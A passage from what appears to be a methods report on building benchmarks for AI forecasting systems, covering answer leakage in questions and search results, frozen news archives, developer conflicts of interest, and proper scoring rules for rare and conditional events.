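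Questions written after the event can contain hints too. Dai, Teehan and Ren used a language model to generate a dataset of questions from news reports. One question is whether someone will discover a body in a rubbish bin on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the answer is probably yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is this specific. They trained a small 2021 language model to answer the dataset's four-option questions without any documents, and it reached up to 80% accuracy, whereas random guessing would give 25%. Questions about AI can have the same fault. For example, "Will an AI system solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026?" includes both the right month and the right one of six open problems.

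Sometimes a question's wording contains the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found this in over 40% of the questions a language model wrote for them from news articles, even though they had told it to avoid this. They had a second model rewrite the offending passages. It is safer to write questions only from material published before the forecast date. FABENCH does this for economic statistics by taking its thresholds from earlier figures. For example, one question is whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. But its developers acknowledge that they could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the other questions.

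A question's presence in the test can give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be certain until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The figure was at least 10% in a dataset by Tao and colleagues.

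The remedy is to include a question only if the organisers could have verified either answer by the day of the test. This excludes questions with distant deadlines. FABENCH doesn't seem to follow this rule. Every question had an answer by 17 September, but some had deadlines as late as the end of December 2026. Some of these may only be deadlines for publishing a figure, but if the question is whether something will happen by December, an answer in September is usually yes.

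### Frozen document collections

The usual way to stop leaks through search is to replace the internet with a fixed collection of old documents. FutureSearch did this in a series of benchmarks that began with *Bench to the Future* (Wildman and colleagues, 2025). The first version had about 20,000 documents per question, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The second has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports as its main result that this version can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score between two systems. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a third, with 1,515 yes-or-no questions and 392 numeric ones.

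FutureSearch collects the documents for each question while the question is still open, so it has to plan each new set before the events happen. It orders the stored pages by live Google rankings, so the "wuhan" problem remains.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, start from a general news archive instead. They combine 18.8 million articles with 1,568 resolved events from Polymarket, 230 of which they keep for evaluation. Each model forecasts an event on several dates and can read only articles dated up to then. Research tools improved the scores of all 12 models, but none of them matched the market. The best Brier score was 0.546, against 0.498 for market prices and 0.771 for giving every option the same probability. (These scores are high because most questions have several options and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them.)

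Ye and colleagues removed events for which the market had been almost certain of the outcome that then occurred. The same filter would distort a benchmark for rare events. Suppose 100 questions each have a market price of 2%, and two resolve yes. If 98% counts as almost certain, the filter removes the 98 questions that resolved no and keeps the two that resolved yes. A forecaster who correctly said 2% every time would then appear to be wrong on every remaining question.

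Frozen collections also miss evidence, and this matters more for AI than for most topics. In FABENCH, a news archive alone gave models about four fifths of the improvement they got from the archive and the web together. But in technology, health and culture, adding the web roughly doubled the improvement. Wang, Wang and Deng suggest that the best evidence in these fields is often on the websites of companies and regulators, which a news archive may not include. Chandak and colleagues note that some major news agencies, including Reuters and the Associated Press, block the crawler that supplies these archives. A benchmark on AI should therefore save its own dated copies of laboratories' announcements, safety documents and leaderboards.

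The alternative is to let models search the live web and filter the results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences: the search engine's date filter, a language model that looks for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on sites that would reveal the answer. Live search gives models access to more sources, but filters miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 audited search results (1.37%) mentioned something that happened after the cutoff, despite having passed its filter. If leaks are independent, a model that sees 50 such results has a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak, although many leaked facts would be irrelevant to the question.

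The filter can also introduce bias. Wang, Wang and Deng criticise *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) for giving its filter the correct answer, because the filter then withheld a legitimate award forecast that happened to be right. The filter in FABENCH receives neither the question nor the answer. It rejected 16% of pages, and filtering cost about $1,200 in total.

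### Replaced names and shifted dates

Organisers can try to disguise events that a model may have learned about in training. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses timelines of five real events, including the dispute over banning TikTok in the US and the escalation of American tariffs. Its software replaces every name and shifts all the dates in a timeline by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. Three language models then try to identify the event, and the software changes more details if they come close. The models being tested see the timeline up to a cutoff and forecast what happens next, without web search.

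The benchmark has 25 cutoffs for each event. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, scoring 75.0 out of 100, while a simple guessing strategy scores about 50. The score is the average of a measure for probabilities and a measure for dates. The probability measure uses absolute error, which is not a proper score, but the models ranked in the same order under the Brier and logarithmic scores.

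Restoring the real names and dates raised the probability score by only 1.0 point on average. Either memory helped little with these events or the models recognised them despite the disguise, though the attempts at identification make the second explanation less likely. The method would probably work less well for AI, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and a timeline of their releases would be easy to recognise. A successful disguise would also remove useful evidence, since forecasters couldn't use what they know about a company's past behaviour. Only an invented, simulated world would rule out recognition entirely.

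### Conditions to fix and record

A model can get different results on the same questions under different test conditions, so organisers should fix the following conditions in advance and publish them with the scores.

| Condition | Suggested rule | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Run every model without search and again with the same search tools | Search added 5.8 points to Kimi K3's Brier Index in FABENCH but only 2.4 to that of Claude Opus 5.5 |
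| Market price | Hide it in the main run and block prediction-market sites | Some models copy the price when they see it |
| Scaffold | Use one program and prompt for all models, and rank developers' own systems separately | Three scaffolds lowered a model's overall SocietyBench score by 0.3 to 2.9 points |
| Budget | Limit tool calls and spending per forecast, and record how much each model used | Letting GPT-5.5 keep notes between dates cut its cost in Forecast-Dojo from $5.85 to $3.90 per forecast |
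| Samples | Ask each question the same number of times and decide beforehand how to combine the answers | Average scores in Forecast-Dojo varied between repeated runs |
| Forecast deadline | Use the same deadline for models, people and market prices | The market's Brier score in Forecast-Dojo improved from 0.597 early in an event to 0.438 late in it |
| Missing answers | Announce one rule for refusals and unreadable answers | About 19% of gpt-oss-120b's answers in one Forecast-Dojo setting were unusable |

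Allowing search can change how models rank. In FABENCH, Claude Opus 5.5 came first without search but fourth with it, when it read less than one page per question. Across the eight models that used search, the number of pages a model read correlated closely with how much search improved its score (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings). A leaderboard with search therefore partly measures how much a model reads by default, and organisers should report the number of pages read alongside the score.

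Repeated samples are useful but expensive. Ye and colleagues asked for four forecasts on each of 797 combinations of event and date. At $5.85 per forecast, a full run with GPT-5.5 would cost about $18,650.

It is hard to hide the market price from models because they may have seen human forecasts in training. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023.

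### Models with an outdated picture of AI

A model's information about AI ends at its training cutoff, and it may treat the current date as even earlier. Chandak and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, usually treated questions about 2024 as questions about the future. According to Wang, Wang and Deng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 with a training cutoff in April. Without search, it has no access to its own score on ARC-AGI-3.

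Organisers could measure how much this matters by running each AI question twice, once with only the question and the current date, and once with a dated briefing added. The briefing would list the leading models and their release dates, the best scores on major tests, recent spending and the laws in force, with a source and date for each item. It should leave out forecasts and market prices. All models in a round should get the same briefing. Its writers shouldn't see the questions, because their choice of facts could then hint at the answers. In a pastcast, the writers would have to work from saved copies of leaderboards.

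Suppose the question is whether any model will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3, with the Standard harness, by 30 June 2027. A model might say 15% on its own and 70% after reading a briefing that says Astra has already scored 62.7%. If the answer is yes, its Brier score is 0.72 without the briefing and 0.09 with it. The average difference over many questions would measure how much accuracy the model loses through outdated knowledge. If it still underestimated AI progress with the briefing, the problem would be its judgement, which Alexander suspects is also true of human forecasters. A third run with search would show whether the model can find the relevant facts by itself.

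Doing both runs doubles the cost. A briefing full of recent breakthroughs could also push models towards overestimating progress, so the briefing should list delays and failed predictions as well. None of the benchmarks described above compares two such runs.

### Forecasts about a model's own developer

Answers to AI questions can also leak through a model's own name. FABENCH includes the market question "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?", and two of the models tested on it were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. If the instructions give either model its name, it can infer that GPT-6 exists and that the answer is probably yes. No search filter would catch this, so organisers should remove model names from the instructions and exclude questions about a model's own release from its pastcasts.

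Live tests have a related weakness, because some people may know the answer before the public does. OpenAI employees may know in November whether the company will release a model by the end of December. If OpenAI enters its own forecasting system, that information could reach the system through its prompt or later training. The company can also influence the outcome, since it chooses its release dates, decides which test results to announce and judges whether its models meet its own safety thresholds. It seems unlikely to delay a major release to win a forecasting question, but it could easily publish a test score a week earlier.

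As a simple precaution, organisers can label each question with the companies that could know or affect its answer. When ranking a company's models, they can then leave out the questions labelled with that company and report those results separately. Suppose an OpenAI model has a mean Brier score of 0.10 on questions about OpenAI and 0.16 on questions about other laboratories, while models from elsewhere average 0.15 and 0.17. The OpenAI model is better by 0.05 on the first set and by 0.01 on the second, so its advantage is 0.04 larger on questions about its own developer. This would give organisers a reason to examine those questions, but it wouldn't prove that the model had inside information, since its training data may contain more public text about OpenAI.

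Organisers should also run the models themselves, using the public versions, and keep the questions secret until the forecast deadline. Even then, questions to a closed model pass through its developer's servers. Organisers can avoid this only by using models whose weights they can download and run on their own computers.

Benchmark builders can also have conflicts of interest. FutureSearch develops the Bench to the Future series and enters its own bot in FutureEval, and Epoch AI takes its BTF-3 results from FutureSearch's website. An outside group should rerun a sample of the forecasts before anyone relies on a ranking that includes the builder's own system, though none of this is evidence of unfair scoring.

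## Scoring forecasts of rare events

Suppose a benchmark asks 1,000 questions about possible AI incidents, each with a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who always says 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for one who knows the true probability and always says 1%. On the Brier Index, these scores become 90.00% and 90.05%. Both forecasters would look excellent and almost identical on a leaderboard, even though a government that relied on the first would ignore the risk altogether.

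The scores are close because they mostly reflect how often the events happen. If an event has true probability p, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is 0.0099 for both forecasters. The second term is the excess loss, which is only 0.01² = 0.0001 for a forecast of 0%.

Under the logarithmic score, the excess loss is the expected score for reporting f minus the expected score for reporting p:

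[−p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f)] − [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The expected excess loss under the logarithmic score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p, f), which also appears in the formula for the value of information. The Brier excess loss depends on the absolute difference between the forecast f and the true probability p, whereas for small probabilities the logarithmic excess loss depends much more on their ratio.

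### How many questions it takes

An expected difference is only useful if it is large compared with the noise. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, work out how noisy the difference between two forecasters' scores is. On any one question, this difference can take only two values, one if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If the gap between the two values is G, the difference has a variance of p(1 − p)G². Over N independent questions, the standard error of its average is G√(p(1 − p)/N). The excess loss equals two standard errors when

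N = 4p(1 − p)G² / (excess loss)².

For the Brier score, G is 2|f − p|, so the formula simplifies to N = 16p(1 − p)/(f − p)². With a true probability of 1% and a forecast of 2%, this gives 16 × 0.0099/0.0001 = 1,584 questions. For the logarithmic score, G is the difference between the two forecasts' log odds, where the log odds of f are ln(f/(1 − f)). In the same example, G is 0.703 and the excess loss is 0.00312, so N is about 2,010.

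The table compares four forecasters with a perfect one when the true probability is 1%.

| Forecast | Excess Brier loss | Excess logarithmic loss | Questions needed (Brier) | Questions needed (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite | 1,580 | Enough for one event to happen |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 | 1,960 | 1,070 |
| 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.0019 | 6,340 | 5,110 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 1,580 | 2,010 |

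Detecting the 2% forecaster's error with the Brier score would take more than three ForecastBench rounds of 500 questions each, even if every question had a true probability of 1%. With that many questions, the observed difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly twice as many questions, and more still if some of them depended on the same developments.

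When the true probability is 1%, exposing a forecaster who says 0.1% takes about half as many questions with the logarithmic score as with the Brier score, but exposing one who says 2% takes more. The Brier score penalizes forecasts of 0% and 2% equally, and Serafini and colleagues point out that under this score a forecast of zero beats any forecast above twice the true probability. The logarithmic score penalizes zero heavily, but it penalizes halving the true probability (0.0019) less than doubling it (0.0031), and someone who mainly fears underestimates might want the opposite.

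### Both scores count events

If two forecasters each give the same probability to every question, the only thing about the outcomes that affects their ranking is the number of events. Let the lower forecast be a and the higher one b, and suppose k of the N events happen. The higher forecast has the better total Brier score when

k/N > (a + b)/2,

and the better total logarithmic score when

k/N > L/(L + ln(b/a)), where L = ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

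The two rules therefore differ only in the break-even frequency. For forecasts of 1% and 2%, the break-even frequency is 1.50% under the Brier score and 1.44% under the logarithmic score. The gap is wider for forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, where the frequencies are 0.55% and 0.39%. On 1,000 questions, the 1% forecaster needs at least six events to beat the 0.1% forecaster under the Brier score, but only four under the logarithmic score.

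If the true probability is 1%, the wrong forecaster scores better about 7% of the time under the Brier score and 1% of the time under the logarithmic score. If it is 0.1%, this happens less than 0.1% of the time under the Brier score and about 2% of the time under the logarithmic score, so the choice between them depends partly on which of these errors is more important to avoid.

If a pandemic with a yearly probability of 2% arrives after 50 years, people who said 2% every year will have a lower, and therefore better, total Brier score than people who said 0%. The totals are 49 × 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.98 for the 2% forecaster and 1.00 for the 0% forecaster. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* uses this example but suggests that people who said about 0% would still have the better record. The break-even frequency is 1%, so that would be true only if the pandemic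 took more than 100 years to arrive.

A forecaster can have the better score without much evidence that they are the better forecaster. Serafini and colleagues consider 10,000 forecasts of whether an earthquake will happen in a given area. One forecaster gives every area a 0.1% chance and the other gives a third of that. The researchers declare a winner only if a confidence interval for the event frequency lies entirely above or below the frequency at which the two forecasters would score equally. If 0.1% is correct, the expected number of earthquakes is ten, but declaring the right winner takes at least 13 under the Brier score and 12 under the logarithmic score. They reach no verdict 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% with the logarithmic score.

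Because the scores here depend only on how many events happen, testing the count directly is often simpler. Suppose a model's forecasts on 400 independent questions average 1%, which implies four events, and eight happen. If the forecasts were correct, the chance of at least eight events would be 5%, so this is moderate evidence that the model's probabilities are too low. A 95% interval for the ratio of the true event rate to the forecast rate runs from about 0.9 to 3.9, so the model could be almost right or could be underestimating the risk by a factor of nearly four.

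The count test needs about a quarter as many questions as a Brier comparison with a perfect forecaster. It measures how far the observed frequency is from the model's forecast, while the Brier comparison measures how far it is from the midpoint between the model's forecast and the perfect forecaster's. The second distance is half as large, so detecting it takes four times as many questions. But the count test checks only the average level of the forecasts. Forecasts of 0% on 200 random questions and 2% on the other 200 would also give an expected total of four events, but they would be useless for telling which risks are greater.

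The test is also weak at detecting whether a model exaggerates risks. With four events expected, the chance of seeing none is 1.8%, and the chance of seeing at most one is 9%, so even a single event would be little evidence of exaggeration.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Few of the events happen, but scoring forecasters only on those that do would make 100% the best forecast for every question. Giving those events extra weight also distorts the incentives. If a Brier score counts ten times as much when an event happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is p minimizes their expected score, 10p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², by reporting f = 10p/(10p + 1 − p). A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% should then report 9.2%.

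*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same thing for forecasts of a quantity. It compares three forecasters of a simulated, partly predictable quantity. The first knew the predictable part and used it correctly. The second ignored it and gave the same general forecast every time. The third, the extremist, always added 2.5 standard deviations to the first forecaster's number. Over all 10,000 simulated outcomes, their average absolute errors were 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the smallest error, at 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the first forecaster and 2.04 for the second. The extremist also went from last on all outcomes to first on the highest 5% with full probability distributions and proper scores.

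The reversal also appeared in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time did best overall. But a simpler model with fixed volatility looked better on the roughly 10% of quarters with unusually low growth. On the quarters with unusually high inflation, all four models seemed to forecast it better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

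*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that splitting the results by outcome is also misleading, even if none are discarded. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 events and ten happen, a table of those ten shows a forecast of 1% for every one. After a serious AI incident, journalists will probably praise whoever predicted it and criticise those who gave it a low probability. To judge either group fairly, readers would need all their forecasts of incidents, including those that didn't happen. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's research on a *Wall Street Journal* survey, in which economists who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

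### Forecasts of exactly zero

The logarithmic score gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens, which makes the forecaster's average over the benchmark infinite too. A model that rounds its forecasts to whole percentages is likely to incur this penalty eventually. Organisers who use the logarithmic score therefore need some limit on forecasts or penalties, but not every limit keeps the score proper.

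Organisers can safely put a floor under forecasts by scoring anything below 0.1% as 0.1%, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who believes 1% still gets the best expected score by saying 1%. One who believes 0.02% gets the same score for any answer from 0% to 0.1% and a worse expected score for anything higher, so they have no reason to lie. The score remains proper but is no longer strictly proper, because the honest answer is not always the only best one. With the floor, scores can't distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, but a set of 1,000 questions is too small to do that reliably anyway.

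Capping the penalty creates an incentive to lie. Suppose the organisers limit the penalty for any event to 4.61, which is the penalty after a forecast of 1%, and leave the scores for non-events unchanged. Someone who believes the probability is 2% and forecasts 2% has an expected penalty of 0.02 × 3.91 + 0.98 × 0.020 = 0.098. Forecasting 0% instead lowers it to 0.02 × 4.61 = 0.092. Anyone who believes the probability is less than about 2.7% minimises their expected penalty by claiming that the event is impossible. Deleting the infinite scores would be even worse, because a forecast of 0% would then never be penalised.

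Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of scores that stay finite at zero and are still strictly proper. Applied to a yes-or-no question, the penalty is

- the integral of (1 − t)/(t + ε)^α from t = f to 1 if the event happens, and
- the integral of t/(t + ε)^α from t = 0 to f if it doesn't.

The small positive number ε keeps the penalty finite. The exponent α controls how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 0, the formula gives half the Brier score. With α = 1 and ε = 0.001, the penalty for a forecast of zero is 5.9 if the event happens. When α is above 1.5, the formula penalizes underestimating a small probability by some factor more than overestimating it by the same factor.

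Parulekar and Liu designed the scores for a different problem, estimating how often a small language model produces a particular rare output. They had reliable values for the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Part of their method weights each case by its true probability, so a forecasting benchmark would have to use a reference forecast in place of that probability. In their tests, a method that tended to overestimate risks scored worse than the competing method when penalties were roughly symmetric, but could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. Organisers should therefore choose α before they see any results, based on what the forecasts are for.

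### Getting more information from rare events

Organisers can arrange the questions and results to learn more from the events that occur, although changing the score doesn't make more events happen.

**Grouping by an earlier forecast.** Lerch and colleagues explain that sorting questions by forecast, unlike sorting them by outcome, doesn't penalize honest forecasters. A benchmark can group questions into bands by a reference forecast made before the test, then compare the expected and actual number of events in each band. Suppose a model produces these results on 2,000 questions.

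| Reference forecast | Questions | Events the model expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 700 | 7 | 8 |
| 2% to 5% | 300 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 2,000 | 18 | 21 |

The total number of events is close to the forecast total, but four events occurred in the lowest band, where the forecasts implied only one. If the forecasts were right, the chance of at least four events in that band would be 1.9%, and the chance of an excess this unlikely in at least one of the three bands would be about 4.5%. The result isn't conclusive, but it gives the organisers a reason to collect more questions in the lowest band.

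The bands should come from the same reference forecast for every model. If they came from one model's own forecasts, the lowest band would include many questions on which that model's forecast was too low. That model would then look worse in that band than an equally good model whose errors fell on other questions.

**Several thresholds on one quantity.** Although the answers all depend on the same number, lower thresholds can provide evidence about a model's forecasts long before the highest one is crossed. Suppose a model forecasts 100 separate quantities, such as the damage from different kinds of AI-assisted crime. For each, it names the values that it thinks the outcome has a 20%, 5% and 1% chance of exceeding. If the forecasts are right, about 20, 5 and 1 outcomes should exceed these values, and the chances of seeing at least 32, 11 and 3 are 0.3%, 1% and 8%. If those were the actual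 counts, the 20% thresholds would provide strong evidence of a problem that the 1% thresholds alone wouldn't reveal.

This approach is limited because a model can be right about moderate outcomes and wrong about extreme ones. If damage usually follows a familiar pattern but occasionally spreads through thousands of companies at once, good forecasts at the 20% threshold don't show that the model accounts for how such a spread would happen. A threshold series can show that a model's risk estimates are too low, but it can't confirm that the estimates for the most extreme outcomes are right.

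**Threshold-weighted scores.** The continuous ranked probability score is a standard way to combine all possible thresholds on a quantity into one number, by adding up the Brier score for each. Organisers who care most about large losses can give more weight to high thresholds. The weighted score is still proper because the weights depend on the thresholds and not on the outcome. In the simulation with the extremist, Lerch and colleagues found that it restored the correct ranking, with scores of 0.018 for the best forecaster, 0.019 for the one who ignored the predictable part and 0.575 for the extremist.

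The method can expose a gross exaggeration, but it hardly separates the other two, at 0.018 and 0.019. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores had no consistent advantage in identifying the better of two forecasts. In one experiment, extreme outcomes were more common than in a normal distribution, and the researchers compared a forecast that partly allowed for this with one that didn't. With samples of 100 and a high enough threshold, the weighted scores increasingly favoured the worse forecast. If no outcome crosses the threshold, the forecast that gave the lowest probability of crossing it gets the best score.

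The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, provides a theoretical reason to keep the ordinary logarithmic score for such comparisons. According to the lemma, the most powerful test for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses is based on how many times more probable one made the outcomes than the other did. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio. The lemma doesn't strictly apply when both forecasts are wrong. Weighted scores can still be useful for reporting performance on the outcomes that matter most, but they don't reduce the number of questions needed.

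**Precursor events.** Organisers can also ask about more common events that tend to come before a disaster. Suppose a model forecasts a 20% chance a year, for each large developer, that an AI agent breaks into an outside company's systems during a test, and a 2% chance that such a break-in causes more than $1 billion of damage. The forecast risk by this route is then 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4% a year for each developer. Organisers can check the break-in forecast fairly quickly, because a count test needs only about 64 questions to distinguish a true rate of 20% from a forecast of 10%.

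Organisers can't use precursor questions to check the second number, the share of break-ins that would cause that much damage. If only 0.2% would, the risk is 0.04%, and the model has overstated it tenfold without scoring any worse on the precursor questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* warns that short-term proxies bring their own problems, and this applies to precursors. A disaster may happen without the expected precursor, or a break-in may lead companies to improve their security and so make the disaster less likely. Precursor questions are worth including, but organisers should report them as a test of forecasting precursors, not disasters.

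**Finer probability scales.** A model that can answer only in whole percentages cannot express a probability of 0.3%. Forecasts of rare events therefore need decimals, but allowing them may not be enough, because models tend to use only a few familiar numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer quiz questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

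The models gave more informative ratings on a scale from 0 to 20, but forecasting benchmarks shouldn't necessarily use one. Its smallest step is five percentage points, which would exclude almost every forecast that matters here. Dai and Wang also measured models' confidence in answers they had already given, where most ratings are high, rather than forecasts of unlikely events. Their results do suggest that adding decimals alone won't stop a model from giving the same few numbers.

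It may be better to let models choose from a list such as 1 in 30, 1 in 100, 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. Adjacent options differ by about a factor of three, and all of them are round numbers. Organisers could also try telling the model not to favour round numbers unnecessarily, as a prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) does. They should compare such formats on a small set of questions and then use the same one for every model.

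Organisers can also get finer forecasts from a coarse scale. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a system that averages all the answers a model might have given, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. If a model has a 30% chance of answering 0%, a 60% chance of answering 1% and a 10% chance of answering 2%, the average is 0.8%. When a developer doesn't reveal these chances, organisers can approximate them by asking the same question many times. The average is more precise than a single answer but not necessarily more accurate, since a model may be consistently wrong by a factor of ten.

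### Comparing scores with a base rate

Most of a Brier score reflects how often the events happen, so a score means little unless readers know what a forecaster could get by ignoring the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) compares six models with a reference that always gives the overall frequency of yes answers as its forecast. Its benchmark, Resolved Market Forecasting, contains 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket on nine topics. The models received only the text of each question, without search or market prices.

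On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, the reference had a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models from Anthropic scored between 0.183 and 0.192, 11% to 15% lower than the reference. The larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba scored 0.210, not significantly different from the reference, and the smaller scored 0.234, which is worse. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so comparing the models only with that baseline could make a score of 0.19 look much better than it is.

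Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models barely beat the base rate. That may be too broad, because the newest model they tested came out in December 2025 and none could look anything up. Some models may also have seen answers in their training data. The later questions were meant to fall after every Claude model's training cutoff, but Li and colleagues based the date on the earliest cutoff instead of the latest, and three of the four models have cutoffs after June 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff was January 2026, at least 480 of the 1,152 later questions it answered had resolved before its training data ended. However, it didn't do clearly better than the older Sonnet 4.5, as it should have if it had learned many of the answers.

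The study also reports scores by topic, but some of the variation may come from differences in how often the questions resolved yes. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport. If 14% of the weather questions resolved yes, a reference forecast of 14% on every one would score 0.12, and the model would have shown no skill. Any comparison between topics, such as between AI questions and others, needs a separate base rate for each topic.

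The study provides little evidence about rare events, because its reference score of 0.216 means that the outcomes were split about 32% to 68% (0.32 × 0.68 is roughly 0.216). Its method would also need to change for rare events. Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the same outcomes on which they tested the models, so the reference had information that no forecaster could have had in advance. This hardly matters with 1,500 fairly balanced questions. But on 400 questions with a true probability of 1%, it would improve the reference's expected Brier score by 0.0099/400, or about 0.000025, which is a quarter of the excess loss of a forecaster who predicts 2%. For rare events, the base rate should come from earlier data, and the organisers should publish it before the first question resolves.

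## Scoring conditional forecasts

Suppose a benchmark asks about a leading AI laboratory. Condition A is that the laboratory pauses training of its most capable models for at least four weeks in the first half of 2027. Outcome B is that one of its AI agents breaks into another organisation's computers in the second half of the year. The organisers usually ask for two probabilities, P(B|A) and P(B|not A). At the end of June they learn whether the laboratory paused. They then cancel the forecast for the branch that did not occur, and score the other at the end of the year.

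If a model's forecast for an event is 60% if a laboratory pauses and 20% if it doesn't, and the laboratory never pauses, the organisers score only the 20% forecast. They can judge the model's forecasts that assume a pause only from other questions, where a pause occurred.

Cancelling a branch doesn't reward dishonesty. Let a be the probability of the condition, q₁ and q₀ the true probabilities of the outcome with and without it, and f₁ and f₀ the forecasts. The expected Brier score is

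a[q₁(1 − q₁) + (f₁ − q₁)²] + (1 − a)[q₀(1 − q₀) + (f₀ − q₀)²].

If the forecaster can't influence a, the best reports are f₁ = q₁ and f₀ = q₀. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves this for proper scores in general. The exception is when the condition can't happen, because f₁ then drops out of the formula and every value of f₁ gets the same score.

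### The cost of cancelled branches

If a benchmark asks 1,000 questions and each question's condition A has a 5% chance of occurring, about 50 forecasts of P(B|A) can be scored, along with about 950 forecasts of P(B|not A). An average over all 1,000 would mostly test ordinary forecasting, because the expected outcome is that A does not occur.

Fifty scored forecasts can reveal only large errors. Under the previous section's Brier score formula, distinguishing a forecast of 24% from a true probability of 60% takes about 30 scored forecasts, or 600 questions if each condition has a 5% chance of being met. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes 384 scored forecasts, or 7,680 such questions.

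Attaching ten outcomes to each condition saves effort, but it means that the 1,000 questions share only 100 conditions. About five of those conditions will come true, so all 50 scored forecasts will depend on those five events. Organisers should therefore publish the number of distinct conditions that came true as well as the number of scored forecasts.

Cancelling also tilts the results towards likely conditions. Suppose the condition has a 50% chance of coming true in half of 1,000 questions and a 5% chance in the other half. About 250 forecasts of P(B|A) from the first half will be scored, but only 25 from the second. If a model's excess Brier loss is 0.01 on the likely conditions and 0.10 on the unlikely ones, its average over the 275 scored forecasts is 0.018. The average would have been 0.055 if every condition had come true, so a model that forecasts well only in familiar situations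 would appear to have a third of its actual excess loss.

### Reweighting

Organisers can correct the bias by dividing each score by the probability of the branch that occurred. A forecast on a 5% condition then counts 20 times and one on a 50% condition counts twice. In the example, the 25 forecasts and the 250 forecasts each carry half the total weight, and the weighted average is 0.055, the correct value.

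The correction makes the result noisier, because 25 forecasts now carry half the total weight. A standard measure of effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000²/11,000, or about 91, so the 275 scored forecasts are about as informative as 91 equally weighted ones.

Organisers should divide the weighted total by the weights of the conditions that came true, not by the number of questions asked. Otherwise, luck with the conditions changes everyone's score. With 1,000 conditions at 5%, 57 could easily come true instead of the expected 50, which alone would raise the average penalty by 14%.

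The weights also require a probability for each condition, and nobody knows the true one. Boeken and colleagues note that the theory behind this method needs either the true probability or an unbiased estimate, and that it is unclear whether such an estimate exists. A benchmark can tolerate some error here. If a condition's true probability is 2% and the organisers use 5%, its weight is 20 when it should be 50, which leaves some of the tilt in place but creates no incentive to misreport forecasts. However, the weights must come from a reference forecast that the organisers fix in advance. If they came from each model's own P(A), a model could lower its expected penalty by misstating that probability.

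Reporting results separately for each range of P(A), such as under 10%, 10% to 30% and over 30%, may be more useful than any weighted average. It requires no weights, and readers can see how few forecasts the results for unlikely conditions are based on.

### Asking for all four combinations

In 2024, ForecastBench asked for the probability of every combination of answers to two yes-or-no questions. This avoids cancellation because one of the four combinations always happens.

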